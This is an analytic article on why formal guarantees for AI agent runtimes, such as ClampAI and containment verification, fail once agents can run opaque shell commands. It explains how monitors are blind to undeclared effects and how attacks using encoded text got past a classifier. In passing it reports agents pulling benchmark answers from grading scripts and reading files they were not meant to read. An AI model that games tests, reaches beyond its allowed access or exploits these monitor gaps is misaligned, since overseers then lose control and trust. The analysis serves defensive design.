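# Limits of formal safety guarantees for AI agents that run shell commands and code

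## What do formal guarantees for an agent's actions promise, and what do they assume?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by requesting tool calls, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. Ordinary software carries out each action and adds the result to the model's next input, which the model uses to make its next request. Because these actions can change real files, accounts and machines, developers have put software between the model and its tools to decide whether each action may run. Some developers also provide proofs about this software. Roughly, they promise that the user's declared rules will hold after every action, that the software can undo an action exactly, and that spending will stay under a fixed limit.

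Such proofs are appealing because they don't depend on how the model behaves. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) point out that safety training, inspection of a model's written reasoning and similar methods all rest on learned behaviour, which nobody can verify formally. The software around the model is conventional code, so a proof can cover every case. They therefore treat the model as a source of arbitrary requests and prove that the surrounding software responds safely to each one. In verification, this is called havoc, meaning a step that may leave the variables it affects with any values. The guarantee holds however capable or devious the model is, but it can fail if an action has an effect on the world that the proof's description of actions leaves out. Coding agents are exposed to this problem because they rely heavily on the shell, whose effects nobody describes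 in advance.

### Why agents end up with a shell

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a compact version of the loop in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. Each turn has a reasoning step, an action and an observation, and the model can choose among eight tools for working on a project. Seven of the tools are narrow. For instance, `edit_file` takes a path, the old text and the new text, so the software can determine from the arguments alone which file is about to change and how. The eighth tool, `bash`, gives the model a shell, the program through which a Linux user types commands and starts other programs. Its main arguments are a command, a time limit and a working directory, with no description of what the command will change. The command might list a directory or erase it. An *opaque command* is a shell command or piece of code that an agent hands over for execution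 with no declared effects.

Even simple bookkeeping can depend on which tools the agent has. Fan and colleagues' file tools block edits to any file the agent has not yet read, and they update a record of each file's state. Leaving the agent with only bash removed this tracking, and the researchers warn readers to take that into account when interpreting their comparison.

Developers keep the shell because capable models do more with it. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 simulated office tasks at an invented software company and 480 in banking, consulting and corporate law. Agents with bash alone scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher at the software company than agents with a catalogue of typed tools (tools with a fixed purpose and fixed arguments), and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on the professional tasks. They also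 used 19 to 72% fewer tokens. Giving agents both bash and the catalogue produced no detectable gain over bash alone. The gap at the software company may be partly due to the catalogue, because the 60 tools the researchers wrote for it did not cover every service function that a shell can reach.

The advantage of using only bash also depends on the model. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the largest Nemotron-3 model scored 3.6 points higher on one coding benchmark and 5.6 points higher on another when it had only bash, at 53% and 30% lower cost, but the smallest model in the family scored 15.0 and 10.1 points lower.

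The share of tool calls that go to bash varies with the task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that bash made up 50.5 to 87.8% of tool calls on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, and 53.2 to 79.5% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents program game rules, the share was 30.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. The coding sessions traced in *TraceLab* (2026) contain 54 tools for Claude and 31 for OpenAI's Codex, but command execution is the most common call for both. The test software used in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) provides fifteen tools, but a model typically uses two, a shell and an editor.

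The number of calls understates how much agents run through the shell, because one call can hold a whole program. At the simulated software company, Mak and colleagues found a median of four commands per bash call. On the professional tasks, the median call was twelve lines long, and about two thirds of calls contained markers of loops or conditions. The effects also reach beyond one machine. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers nearly two million tool calls by coding agents, an agent's last call before answering its user is most often a version-control command that commits the work or pushes it to a server.

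An agent with shell access can also reach things that nobody thought to put on a list. While preparing their experiment, Mak and colleagues found such agents taking answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and reading the simulated coworkers' files instead of writing to the coworkers. The researchers then blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files.

### The runtime and its model of the world

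The *runtime* is the ordinary software between model and tools that receives each proposed action and decides whether it runs. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), the model proposes actions, and a small checked program has the final authority to permit or block them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a design in which an operation runs only if the requesting process holds a right to the resource, the task's own ceiling allows the operation, a policy or a person approves it, and enough budget remains.

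ClampAI, a Python package by a developer at the National University of Singapore who signs as Ambar, is a useful example because its documentation states the limits of its guarantees. The project is small. PyPI's *recent updates for clampai* (2026), the release feed of the public index for Python packages, lists two versions, 1.0.0 and 1.0.1, which appeared within an hour of each other on 28 February 2026 under a single author's address. Before that, the author had only reserved a name, ConstrAI, and withdrew the reservation when renaming the project. The argument does not depend on how widely people use the package.

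ClampAI checks an action against a *modelled state*, the variables that the runtime keeps about the world, without inspecting the world itself. The state is stored as an unchangeable dictionary such as {emails_sent: 99, errors: 0}. Before an action runs, the checking program, which Ambar calls the kernel, receives the action and its *declared effects*, a machine-readable statement of what the action will change. Each effect has a variable, an operation and a value, as in "increment emails_sent by 1". The package allows seven operations, including setting, incrementing and deleting. The declaration also includes a cost and a flag for whether the action is reversible.

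The user defines two kinds of limit in terms of this model. An *invariant* is a condition on the state that must hold before and after every action. In ClampAI it is a function that takes the state and returns true or false, without reading files, calling services or using random numbers. A blocking invariant stops an action that would violate it, while a monitoring invariant only logs the violation. A *budget* is a fixed total from which the runtime deducts each action's cost, and the runtime refuses any action that costs more than what remains.

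*Rollback* means returning the state to exactly what it was before an action. It differs from *compensation*, a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the earlier state, as a refund offsets a payment.

### One check, step by step

Suppose a user allows at most 100 emails, so the invariant is emails_sent ≤ 100. The budget is $20.00 and the minimum cost of an action is $0.01. The agent has already sent 99 emails, one per action, at $0.10 each, so it has spent $9.90 and has $10.10 left. ClampAI divides the budget by the minimum cost to derive a limit of 2,000 steps.

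The model could now propose a single email or a batch of five. The kernel applies the same six steps to either proposal, starting from the same state.

| Step | One email: declares +1, costs $0.10 | Batch: declares +5, costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the cost at least the minimum? | 0.10 ≥ 0.01, pass | 0.50 ≥ 0.01, pass |
| 2. Does the budget cover it? | 0.10 ≤ 10.10, pass | 0.50 ≤ 10.10, pass |
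| 3. Is a step left? | 100th of 2,000, pass | 100th of 2,000, pass |
| 4. Apply the declared effects to a copy of the state | 99 + 1 = 100 | 99 + 5 = 104 |
| 5. Test the invariant on the copy | 100 ≤ 100, true | 104 ≤ 100, false |
| 6. Commit or reject | Commit: 100 sent, $10.00 left | Reject: 99 sent, $10.10 left |

No email goes out during steps 1 to 5. The kernel does arithmetic on a dictionary, which is possible because the effects arrive as data. Ambar's documentation contrasts this with passing the action as code, which the kernel could not simulate this way. Rejecting the batch leaves the state and the budget unchanged, and the kernel returns the reasons for the rejection. The model may then propose a single email, which would pass.

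The guarantee for invariants follows by induction. Let I(s) mean that the invariant holds in state s, and let E be the effects that an action declares. The kernel computes s′ = apply(E, s) and commits s′ only if I(s′) is true. If I holds in the initial state, it holds after the first committed action, and likewise after each later one. The proof holds regardless of which actions the model proposes, how many, or why. But s and s′ are dictionaries, and the proof does not show that the value of emails_sent matches what a mail server has sent.

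Rollback works on the same object. Suppose the single email was flagged as reversible. ClampAI's rollback function takes the action and the states before and after it, refunds the cost and returns the exact earlier state. The counter goes from 100 back to 99, but the email stays in the recipient's inbox.

### What the "proven" labels cover

Ambar lists eight guarantees. Three are the budget limit, the invariants and rollback. The other five are these: the loop terminates, the spending total never decreases, a rejected action changes nothing, the log reveals tampering, and designated emergency actions can always run. He marks termination and the emergency actions "conditional" and the other six "proven", which he defines as holding unconditionally by construction.

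These labels are the author's own. The package description states the guarantees in plain English and refers readers to MATHEMATICAL_COMPLIANCE.md for the full proofs. Moon and Varshney held their own system to a stricter standard by writing the proof in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks each step mechanically.

"Unconditionally" is also too strong on the documentation's own terms, since Ambar adds that the guarantees hold as long as the developer describes actions through declared effects. How much hangs on that condition is clear from his table for four kinds of action:

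| Kind of action | Example | Budget limit | Invariants | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the modelled state | Add 1 to pages_written | Proven | Proven | Proven |
| Real action with a proxy counter | Send an email and add 1 to emails_sent | Proven | Proven on the proxy | Proven on the proxy |
| Real action with no proxy | A web request with no declared effects | Proven | Not applicable | Not applicable |
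| Opaque shell or code execution | A shell command with no declared effects | Proven | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The guarantee in the top row is complete because it depends on nothing outside the dictionary. Many useful actions belong in the proxy row, where "proven on the proxy" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. For example, the kernel guarantees that the counter never passes 100, but one call to the mail function that goes to a list of forty addresses raises the counter by only one. Whether the user's real limit holds depends on whether a developer thought of mailing lists when writing the declaration.

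If a web request or shell command declares no effects, only the budget guarantee still holds. The kernel can deduct the cost without knowing what the action does, because the cost is set beforehand. Ambar notes that marking the other guarantees "not applicable" is not a bug, since the kernel can simulate and reverse only declared effects. That is correct but understates the problem. After such a command, the invariant still evaluates to true on the modelled state, so the log shows no violation regardless of what happened on the disk.

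### The spec-reality gap

Ambar calls the difference between what an action declares and what it does the *spec-reality gap*. In his example, an action declares that it deletes one file, but its code deletes 100, and the kernel records one. If we added an invariant that allows ten deletions, the kernel would approve ten such actions and refuse the eleventh. By then the actions would have deleted 1,000 files, even though every check had returned the correct result and the proof was still valid.

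The gap can arise even when the developer is careful. ClampAI's documentation recommends replacing a raw deployment command, which pushes a configuration to a cluster of servers, with an action whose only declared effect is to set "deployed" to true. This declaration is accurate, but it omits nearly everything the command might do to the cluster, and some program still has to run the command for the deployment to happen. The kernel can test only rules about "deployed".

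As a partial remedy, ClampAI periodically compares the live environment with the modelled state and halts the agent if they diverge. This check detects a divergence only after the effect has occurred, and only in variables that the model includes.

Koomullil distinguishes two kinds of verification. Computational verification establishes that a stated specification holds for given inputs. Semantic verification would establish that the result is right about the world, but it would require a formal description of the world, and he does not attempt it. In his experiment on a test filesystem, each action carried conditions that had to hold before and after it, and the proof checker Lean tested them. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, short of his 95% target but well above the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden text patterns. It blocked no harmless actions. The remaining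 third of the attacks passed because they satisfied every condition as written, so the proofs were valid but the set of conditions was incomplete. Koomullil could identify from the logs which conditions he would have to extend.

Moon and Varshney's theorem explicitly assumes *effect exclusivity*, which means that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the interface described in the proof and is represented as an event in the model of the system. Under that assumption, every effect obeys the policy, whatever action the agent requests. A typed tool that sends one email can plausibly meet the assumption. A tool that runs arbitrary text in a shell is also called through the interface, but without further information the runtime can record only that some text ran, so the files it deletes and the connections it opens are not represented as events.

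Actions can also fail to reach the interface. Ambar reports that ClampAI caught 35 of the 39 attack methods he tested. The other four used encoded text or selected a function indirectly at runtime, and they got past the package's classification before anything had produced a declaration for the kernel to check. He adds that the kernel itself has no known bypass, which is consistent with these results because the kernel never received those four attacks.

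The *trusted base* is everything a proof depends on but does not cover. For Moon and Varshney, it includes the policy itself, the correspondence between modelled events and real effects, and Dafny's verifier and compiler, but not the AI model. ClampAI's trusted base includes the memory of a running Python program. Ambar concedes that code that deliberately manipulates that memory may bypass the package, and Python code that an agent writes and runs inside the same process could try to do so.

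## Why can an invariant not be enforced on a command that declares no effects?

Suppose an agent works in a folder that holds a company's customer records, and the user's only rule is that the file `customers.db` must exist. The modelled state is {customers_db_exists: true}, and the invariant requires that variable to be true. The agent proposes the shell command `sh cleanup.sh`, which runs a script, and declares no effects for it. The runtime has to decide whether to allow the command before it knows whether the script will delete some temporary files or the database.

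### The check on an empty list always passes

ClampAI's kernel tests the invariant on a copy of the state after applying the command's declared effects. If the command declares none, the copy s′ is identical to the original state s (apply(∅, s) = s), so I(s′) = I(s). The invariant was true before, so the kernel approves the command. It would approve `rm customers.db` with an empty list of effects, even though the command deletes the file. The state model would still list customers_db_exists as true afterwards, so the next command would pass too.

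An example in ClampAI's documentation has this problem, though it isn't presented as a warning. It shows how a program in any language can submit an action to the kernel over HTTP. The sample request describes an API call, gives the current state as `{api_calls: 5}` and lists no effects. The kernel approves the request and returns the state unchanged. The sample server limits `api_calls` to 200 and has a budget of 1,000. At the sample cost of 1 per call, the agent could make 1,000 calls before the budget ran out, and the limit of 200 would never stop it unless the calling program increased `api_calls` itself.

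An empty list of effects can mean that the action changes nothing or that nobody has stated what it changes, and the kernel treats both cases as if the action changed nothing. Dafny, the verification language that Moon and Varshney used for their proof, handles missing declarations better. Leino (2016) explains in *Specification and Verification of OO Software* that a Dafny method's modifies clause limits what the method may change. If a method has no such clause, Dafny rejects it if its code changes any existing object. ClampAI's kernel never compares the list of effects with the action's code.

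### The cautious check refuses everything

If nobody has stated what a command changes, a sound check has to allow for every possibility, which means treating the command as havoc. Course slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, write havoc(x) for such a step when it affects only the variable x. To find out whether an invariant is certain to hold after a step, a verifier computes the step's *weakest precondition* (wp), the least demanding condition on the earlier state that guarantees the invariant afterwards. For havoc the rule is:

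wp(havoc(x), I) = ∀x. I

This means I must hold for every value that x could take. Let e stand for "customers.db exists", and let I be the condition e = true. The weakest precondition is then ∀e. (e = true). This is false because e could be false, so no starting state satisfies it. Even if the file exists now, it might not exist after the command. A runtime that runs only commands whose outcome it can guarantee must therefore refuse this one.

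The same reasoning extends to many variables. An action's *footprint* is everything it can read or change. If a command starts in state s, an invariant is guaranteed to hold afterwards only if it holds in every state that matches s on everything the command cannot change. The rule about `customers.db` would therefore still hold after a command that a sandbox (operating-system restrictions on what a process can reach) blocked from accessing the file. If nobody has limited the footprint, any variable could change, and an invariant is guaranteed only if it is true in every possible state.

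Few invariants are certain to hold after a command whose effects are unknown. The lecture slides *05 Dafny Hoare Logic* show that when the value of a number x is unknown, 0 ≤ x is not guaranteed, but 0 ≤ x·x is, because a square is never negative. In the customer folder, "customers.db exists or does not exist" and "the number of files is not negative" would also hold after any command, but they are always true, so a runtime doesn't need to enforce them.

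The table compares the two checks on three commands, each submitted without declared effects.

| Command | What happens to customers.db | Check on the empty list | Check with havoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls` (list the folder) | It stays | Approve | Refuse |
| `rm customers.db` | It disappears | Approve | Refuse |
| `sh cleanup.sh` | It depends on the script | Approve | Refuse |

Each check gives the same answer for all three commands, so neither separates harmful commands from harmless ones. The havoc check does keep the rule, but only by blocking every shell command.

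Running the command anyway also affects later actions. The proof that an invariant always holds is by induction, and it requires each action to start from a state where the invariant holds. After an opaque command, `customers.db` may no longer exist. Even if the next action is fully declared and only adds a line to a report, the runtime cannot prove that the database exists afterward, because it may already have been missing. The same problem applies to every later action until the runtime establishes the invariant some other way.

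### Two histories with the same record

A more sophisticated monitor would have the same problem, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) show with a general argument in *Cordon*. They describe an agent's run as a history H of events, such as tool calls, results, state changes and messages sent. A monitor M sees only part of this history, written π_M(H), so it cannot distinguish two histories H and H′ when π_M(H) = π_M(H′). If one of them breaks the rules and the other does not, M cannot reliably decide whether to let the effect through.

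Suppose that, in the customer folder, `cleanup.sh` deletes temporary files in one history and `customers.db` in another. The kernel records both as a shell action with a cost of $0.10 and no declared effects. Its verdict depends only on this record, so it must give both histories the same verdict. Approving the command lets the script delete the database in the second history, while refusing it blocks a harmless clean-up in the first. Deciding at random does not help, because the kernel would then approve both with the same probability. If it stopped 90% of the database deletions, it would also stop 90% of the harmless clean-ups.

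This argument applies to any monitor, even a capable language model. A monitor can do better only if the record contains more information. If the record includes the command's text, the monitor can tell `ls` from `rm customers.db`, but it can't tell from the text `sh cleanup.sh` what the script does.

In one test case described by Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating a fault in a checkout system reads a setup note and runs a routine-looking helper command. The command adds data to a configuration file for SSH, the program that controls remote logins. A monitor at the tool request sees only a note and a helper command. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, catches the write because it runs the command away from the real files and inspects the changes before applying them.

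Their main concern is a different blind spot, in monitors that judge each call separately. For example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each call looks acceptable, and the record doesn't show how the calls are connected. With an opaque command, by contrast, the missing information is inside a single call.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

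A monitor may still be able to protect `customers.db` despite these results. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. ClampAI's kernel is the same kind of mechanism, except that it refuses the action and lets the agent propose another instead of stopping the agent.

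Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far in the present run. It cannot look ahead or compare the run with others that might have occurred. Schneider derives from this that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

- Each run complies or fails on its own, whatever other runs are possible.
- Once a run has violated the policy, no later step can repair the violation.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

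A policy that meets all three is a *safety property*, which informally means that some bad thing never happens. "customers.db always exists" qualifies because you can tell from the run alone whether the file disappeared, restoring the file does not change the fact that it was missing, and the deletion happens at a definite step.

Some rules that users care about do not qualify, such as the information-flow rule "Nothing sent to outsiders depends on the customer records." Checking this rule requires comparing what the agent sent with what it would have sent in a run with different records. A monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the agent has read any file, which also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

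A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can detect each relevant step before it happens and stop it. Schneider illustrates this with the ban on sending after reading. His monitor is an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, which has no transition for a send, so an attempted send halts the program. He warns that the automaton enforces the intended rule only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message.

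A rule against deleting `customers.db` would have to define "delete" to include running `rm`, moving the file, overwriting it, calling a Python function that removes files, and running a version-control command that deletes untracked files. Even with a perfect definition, a monitor at the tool boundary cannot apply it, because the monitor receives a whole bash call as one step and the deletion happens inside that step.

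A monitor at the operating-system level receives smaller steps than one that checks tool calls. A process must make a request to the operating system whenever it opens, renames or deletes a file. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce file-access rules here with little overhead, because each request already interrupts the program and hands control to the system. Deleting `customers.db` is a separate step at this level, and the system can refuse it whichever program makes the request. The rule is therefore enforceable, but not by a runtime that receives only tool calls.

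### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney's *containment verification*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, is a proof for a runtime at the tool boundary. The proof assumes nothing about the model, but it requires actions whose effects are known.

In the Dafny code, the model is a method that returns a value of type Action and has no body to analyse, so the verifier must cover every value of that type. The runtime turns each action into a *boundary event*, such as a file read or a tool call, and a rejected action becomes an event with no effect. The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before the action, the action, the event and the state after it. An invariant is the special case in which Π depends only on the state.

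The soundness theorem connects an abstract model of safe behaviour with the runtime's concrete design. It has two premises:

- **Abstract safety.** In the abstract model, the policy holds at every step for every possible sequence of actions.
- **Refinement.** The two systems start in corresponding states. Each concrete step then matches an abstract step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state, and if the abstract step satisfies its policy, so does the concrete one.

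If the abstract system is safe and the concrete system refines it, every step of the concrete system satisfies the policy, no matter what chooses the actions. The proof matches the steps of any concrete run one by one to build an abstract run with the same actions. Abstract safety means that this abstract run obeys the policy at every step, and refinement ensures that the concrete run does too. Dafny checks the proof and then compiles the verified program to Python.

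Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building an agent as a graph of steps. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take further steps only while the total stays under a bound. If the workspace is `/work`, the runtime rejects a request from the model to read `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts. The researchers had language models write the specifications and proofs for two example agents, and Dafny verified each path through the graphs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

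The theorem itself covers only modelled events. A corollary extends it to real effects if each one has a corresponding modelled event, a condition called effect exclusivity. The theorem does not cover direct Python calls, open disk or network access, or operating system faults unless they pass through the verified interface.

If a developer adds bash to the approved list, the agent can call bash with `rm customers.db`. The runtime produces the event "tool call to bash", the policy allows the call because bash is on the list, and the command deletes the file. If the agent runs `cat /etc/passwd`, it reads a file outside the workspace without producing a read event, so the rule about reads never applies. The theorem remains true, but the condition in the corollary fails because no event represents the deletion or the read. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that "a generic shell or eval primitive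 collapses the guarantee onto the primitive" (an eval primitive runs any text it receives as code).

The proof applies havoc to the model's *choice* of action, so it covers any available action, but it relies on each action having known effects. If the model can use a shell, the effect of the action is arbitrary too, and the calculation for `customers.db` shows what remains of the guarantee. The paper recommends keeping the interface narrow and running a sandbox underneath for whatever gets past it. PocketFlow's interface is very narrow, and the paper leaves larger frameworks with dozens of actions to future work.

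Moon and Varshney's experiments also produced a rule that passed because there was nothing to check. One of the example agents may read only documents on an approved list. The safety policy template had no field for documents, only a record of tool calls and a list of allowed tools. When the language model writing the specification could see the agent's source code, it left the record of tool calls empty at every step. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the allowed list" was therefore true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three quality checks, including one designed to detect empty specifications. When the source code was hidden, the language model entered the document reads in the tool-call record, so the rule applied to actual entries. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that the record behind each rule can contain entries. This failure arose without a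 shell, so a machine-checked proof can be empty even when every action is typed.

### Measuring the state between commands

A runtime could check the actual state of its environment instead of relying on its model. Before each command, it could test whether `customers.db` is on the disk and refuse to continue if it is not. ClampAI supports this through `state_fn`, a developer-supplied function that reads live values, such as the number of emails recorded in a database.

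Suppose the limit is again 100 emails and the live counter stands at 98. The agent runs a script that sends 50.

| Moment | Live counter | Is it at most 100? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the script | 98 | Yes | The script runs |
| While the script runs | 98 to 148 | No check takes place | 50 emails go out |
| Before the next command | 148 | No | The runtime refuses the command |

Each measurement is correct, but the agent still exceeds the limit by 48. The refusal applies to the next command, which might have been a harmless `ls`.

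In general, if the runtime allows a command whenever the counter is at most L, and one command can add at most d, the total can reach L + d. The runtime could prevent this by refusing commands once the counter passes L − d. But this requires knowing d, and an upper limit on what a command adds is a partial declaration of its effects. A function that sends one email has a d of 1, but nobody knows d for an arbitrary script. The rule about `customers.db` allows no safety margin, since the file either exists or does not.

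*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) provides the theory behind this delay. It refines Schneider's account by separating *controllable* actions, which a monitor can stop, from *only observable* ones, which it can see but not stop. A clock tick is only observable, because no monitor can stop time. One example policy forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this policy because it can block the logins, even though it cannot prevent the failure. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor cannot enforce this one, because the violation happens when time passes without a delivery. A policy is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action that the monitor could have stopped.

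A runtime that measures only between commands can observe a deletion made by a running command, but not stop it. The runtime can enforce "no new command starts after a measurement finds the file missing", which has the same form as the rule about logins. It can enforce "the file never goes missing" only by refusing harmless commands along with harmful ones. Basin and colleagues don't count this as enforcement, because they require that a monitor never stop a run that complies with the policy.

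ClampAI's reconciler, which compares the live environment with the modelled state, can add a longer delay because it runs in cycles. If it runs after every fifth action and the third action deletes `customers.db`, the fourth and fifth actions still run, and the kernel checks them against a model in which the file exists. If the fourth action mirrors the folder to a backup server, it may delete the backup copy too, in which case the reconciler halts the agent only after both copies are gone. Running the reconciler after every action would have saved the backup but not the original.

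The next measurement cannot detect some violations. A script can delete `customers.db` and create an empty file with the same name, so the file still passes an existence test even though every record is gone. A script can also send a copy of the database to an outside server without changing anything on the disk. Better measurements would catch some of these cases. For example, a fingerprint of the file's contents would reveal the empty replacement, but it would also change with every legitimate update.

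A command can also start a background process that waits a minute and then deletes the file. A measurement shows only the state at the moment the runtime takes it, so one taken as soon as the command returns would find the file in place. The deletion could then happen before or during the next command.

The runtime can partly restore the proof by checking the state after an opaque command. If it confirms that `customers.db` exists and that the command left behind no process that could delete it, the induction can restart from a known state. The guarantee then holds again for declared actions, on the modelled state, until the agent runs another opaque command.

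## Can the effects be worked out by reading the command before it runs?

A runtime could approve opaque commands safely if it could write the missing declaration itself. Before `sh cleanup.sh` runs, the runtime could read the script, work out which files it will change and pass that list to the kernel as declared effects. The proof for invariants would then apply again, provided the list includes everything the script changes. An extra entry only causes a needless refusal, but a missing one can let the script delete `customers.db`.

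### What the text leaves open

The shell rewrites a command before running it, and the outcome depends on facts that don't appear in the command. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) describes this rewriting, called *word expansion*, in four stages. The shell first replaces `~` with the user's home directory, variables with their values, embedded commands with their output and arithmetic with its result. It then splits the results into separate arguments at the spaces, replaces patterns such as `*.tmp` with the names of matching files, and finally removes quotation marks.

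| Command | What its effect depends on |
|---|---|
| `rm $f` | The value of the variable f. If it is "old customers.db", the shell splits it and `rm` deletes two files, `old` and `customers.db`. |
| `rm *.db` | Which files are in the folder at that moment |
| `rm -r data` | The current directory, which an earlier `cd` may have changed |
| `cleanup` | Whether the name belongs to an alias, a function or a program, and which folder comes first in the search path, the list of places where the shell looks for programs |
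| `make clean` | The instructions in a separate file, usually called Makefile |

This dependence also complicates work that aims only to make scripts run faster. In *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues built a compiler that parallelizes a script while it runs, because expansion often depends on the current state of the shell and the files.

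Expansion only determines which program starts and with which arguments. The program may be a binary with no available source code, and it may start other programs. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues give the example of `npm install eslint-scope`, which installs a JavaScript package. One version of that package included a script that ran after installation, read the user's access tokens and sent them over the network. None of this is visible in the command. Some software installers download a script and pass it straight to `sh`, so the code that will run isn't yet on the machine when the runtime reads the command.

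A runtime can fill some of these gaps by looking up the variables, the current directory and the relevant files just before the command starts. This works best for a single short command, but agents often put a whole program into one bash call, and each line can change the variables and files that the next line depends on.

### A clean-up command that can delete everything

Lamprou and colleagues built ef, a tool that captures a command's effects for review, and one of their reasons for building it is a deletion command of the kind a language model might suggest. Its purpose is to empty the folder that contains a script, so that an updater can install a new version there:

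`rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*`

The shell evaluates the innermost part of the command first. `$0` holds the name used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which should leave the script's folder. For example, `/opt/steam/update.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. `cd` then moves to that folder, and `echo $PWD` prints its full path if the move succeeds. Finally, `rm -fr` deletes everything in that folder, including subfolders, without asking for confirmation.

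| Step | Started as `sh /opt/steam/update.sh` | Started as `sh update.sh` from its own folder |
|---|---|---|
| Value of `$0` | `/opt/steam/update.sh` | `update.sh` |
| Value of `${0%/*}` | `/opt/steam` | `update.sh`, since there is no slash to remove |
| `cd` to that value | Succeeds | Fails, because `update.sh` is a file |
| `echo $PWD` | Prints `/opt/steam` | Does not run |
| What `rm -fr` receives | `/opt/steam/*` | `/*` |
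| Result | The script's folder is empty | Everything on the machine that the user has permission to delete is at risk |

The same mistake in the updater for Steam, Valve's games platform, wiped users' files in 2015. The command's text is identical in both columns, so a runtime that has only the text can't determine which result will follow. It could detect that the second result is possible and refuse the command, but that would also block the harmless first case.

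The command is easy to fix, but recognising a correct fix takes more than pattern matching. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, compare two repairs that differ by one character. The first deletes files only if the folder is not `/`, the root of the file system, and the second deletes them only if it is. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in scripts, does not detect that the first repair is safe or that the second is certain to be wrong.

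### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a script with no missing information can be impossible to classify. In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved a general result about partial computable functions, which are the functions that programs compute, including programs that run forever on some inputs. Let P be any set that contains some of these functions but not all of them. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function that program computes belongs to P.

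We can treat the files on the disk before a script runs as its input and the files afterwards as its output. The property could be "when started in the customer folder, the script finishes with `customers.db` gone". Some scripts have this property and others don't, so the theorem applies.

The proof is short in this case. Suppose a procedure D could always decide whether a script has the property. Take any program a and any input i, and write a script with two steps:

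1. Simulate a on input i, without touching any real files.
2. Run `rm customers.db`.

Suppose a checker, D, could read any script and determine whether running it would delete a database. A script could simulate program a on input i and delete the database if and only if the simulation ends. Running D on this script would reveal whether a ever stops on i. Deciding this for every program and input is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve, so D cannot exist.

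Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the correct yes or no for every program. A runtime can still work out that `ls` leaves `customers.db` alone, and can prove the same about a large class of scripts. Exact analysis is also possible in a sufficiently restricted language. If the only instruction is "delete the file with this name", with the name written out, an analyser can read the effects directly from the text. The theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but checking every possible state of a real computer is far beyond practical reach.

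Most importantly for a runtime, the theorem allows procedures that may reject safe programs but never approve unsafe ones. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes one for the scripts in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Each skill has a manifest, a file declaring the capabilities it needs. Let E(p) be the set of effects that script p can have and C the set of effects that the declared capabilities cover. The analysis computes a set Ê(p) that contains E(p) and may be larger, and approves the script only if Ê(p) ⊆ C. Since E(p) ⊆ Ê(p), approval guarantees that the declared capabilities cover every effect the script can have, and an analysis with this guarantee is called *sound*.

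The proposal uses *abstract interpretation*, which runs a program on summaries of values instead of the values themselves. A summary might be an interval for a number or a pattern for a file path. For example, if a script deletes `tmp/1.log`, `tmp/2.log` and so on, the analysis can summarise the paths as "any .log file in `tmp`". If the manifest declares deletions only in `tmp`, the script passes, and `customers.db` is safe. If a script runs `rm $f` and the value of `f` comes from outside the script, the summary is "any path". The analysis then has to reject the script, even if `f` would have named a temporary file.

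The havoc check from the customer folder is the crudest sound analysis, because its Ê(p) always contains every effect. A better analysis approves more harmless commands, but by Rice's theorem, no analysis of arbitrary scripts can approve every harmless one while refusing every harmful one. The more precisely a sound analysis can describe the shell and the programs the shell starts, the more useful commands it can approve.

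### Analysing the shell language

Formal methods can describe the shell language itself. Greenberg and Blatt wrote Smoosh, a mathematical definition of the standard POSIX shell that also runs as a working shell. On three test suites, it followed the standard more closely than the seven existing shells they compared it with, including bash. The standard leaves some behavior open. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in its text, so an analysis that is correct for one shell may be wrong for another. Smoosh can also simulate requests to the operating system, which lets a user step through a command's expansion without running the command. But a definition of the shell language doesn't cover what an external program does after the shell starts it.

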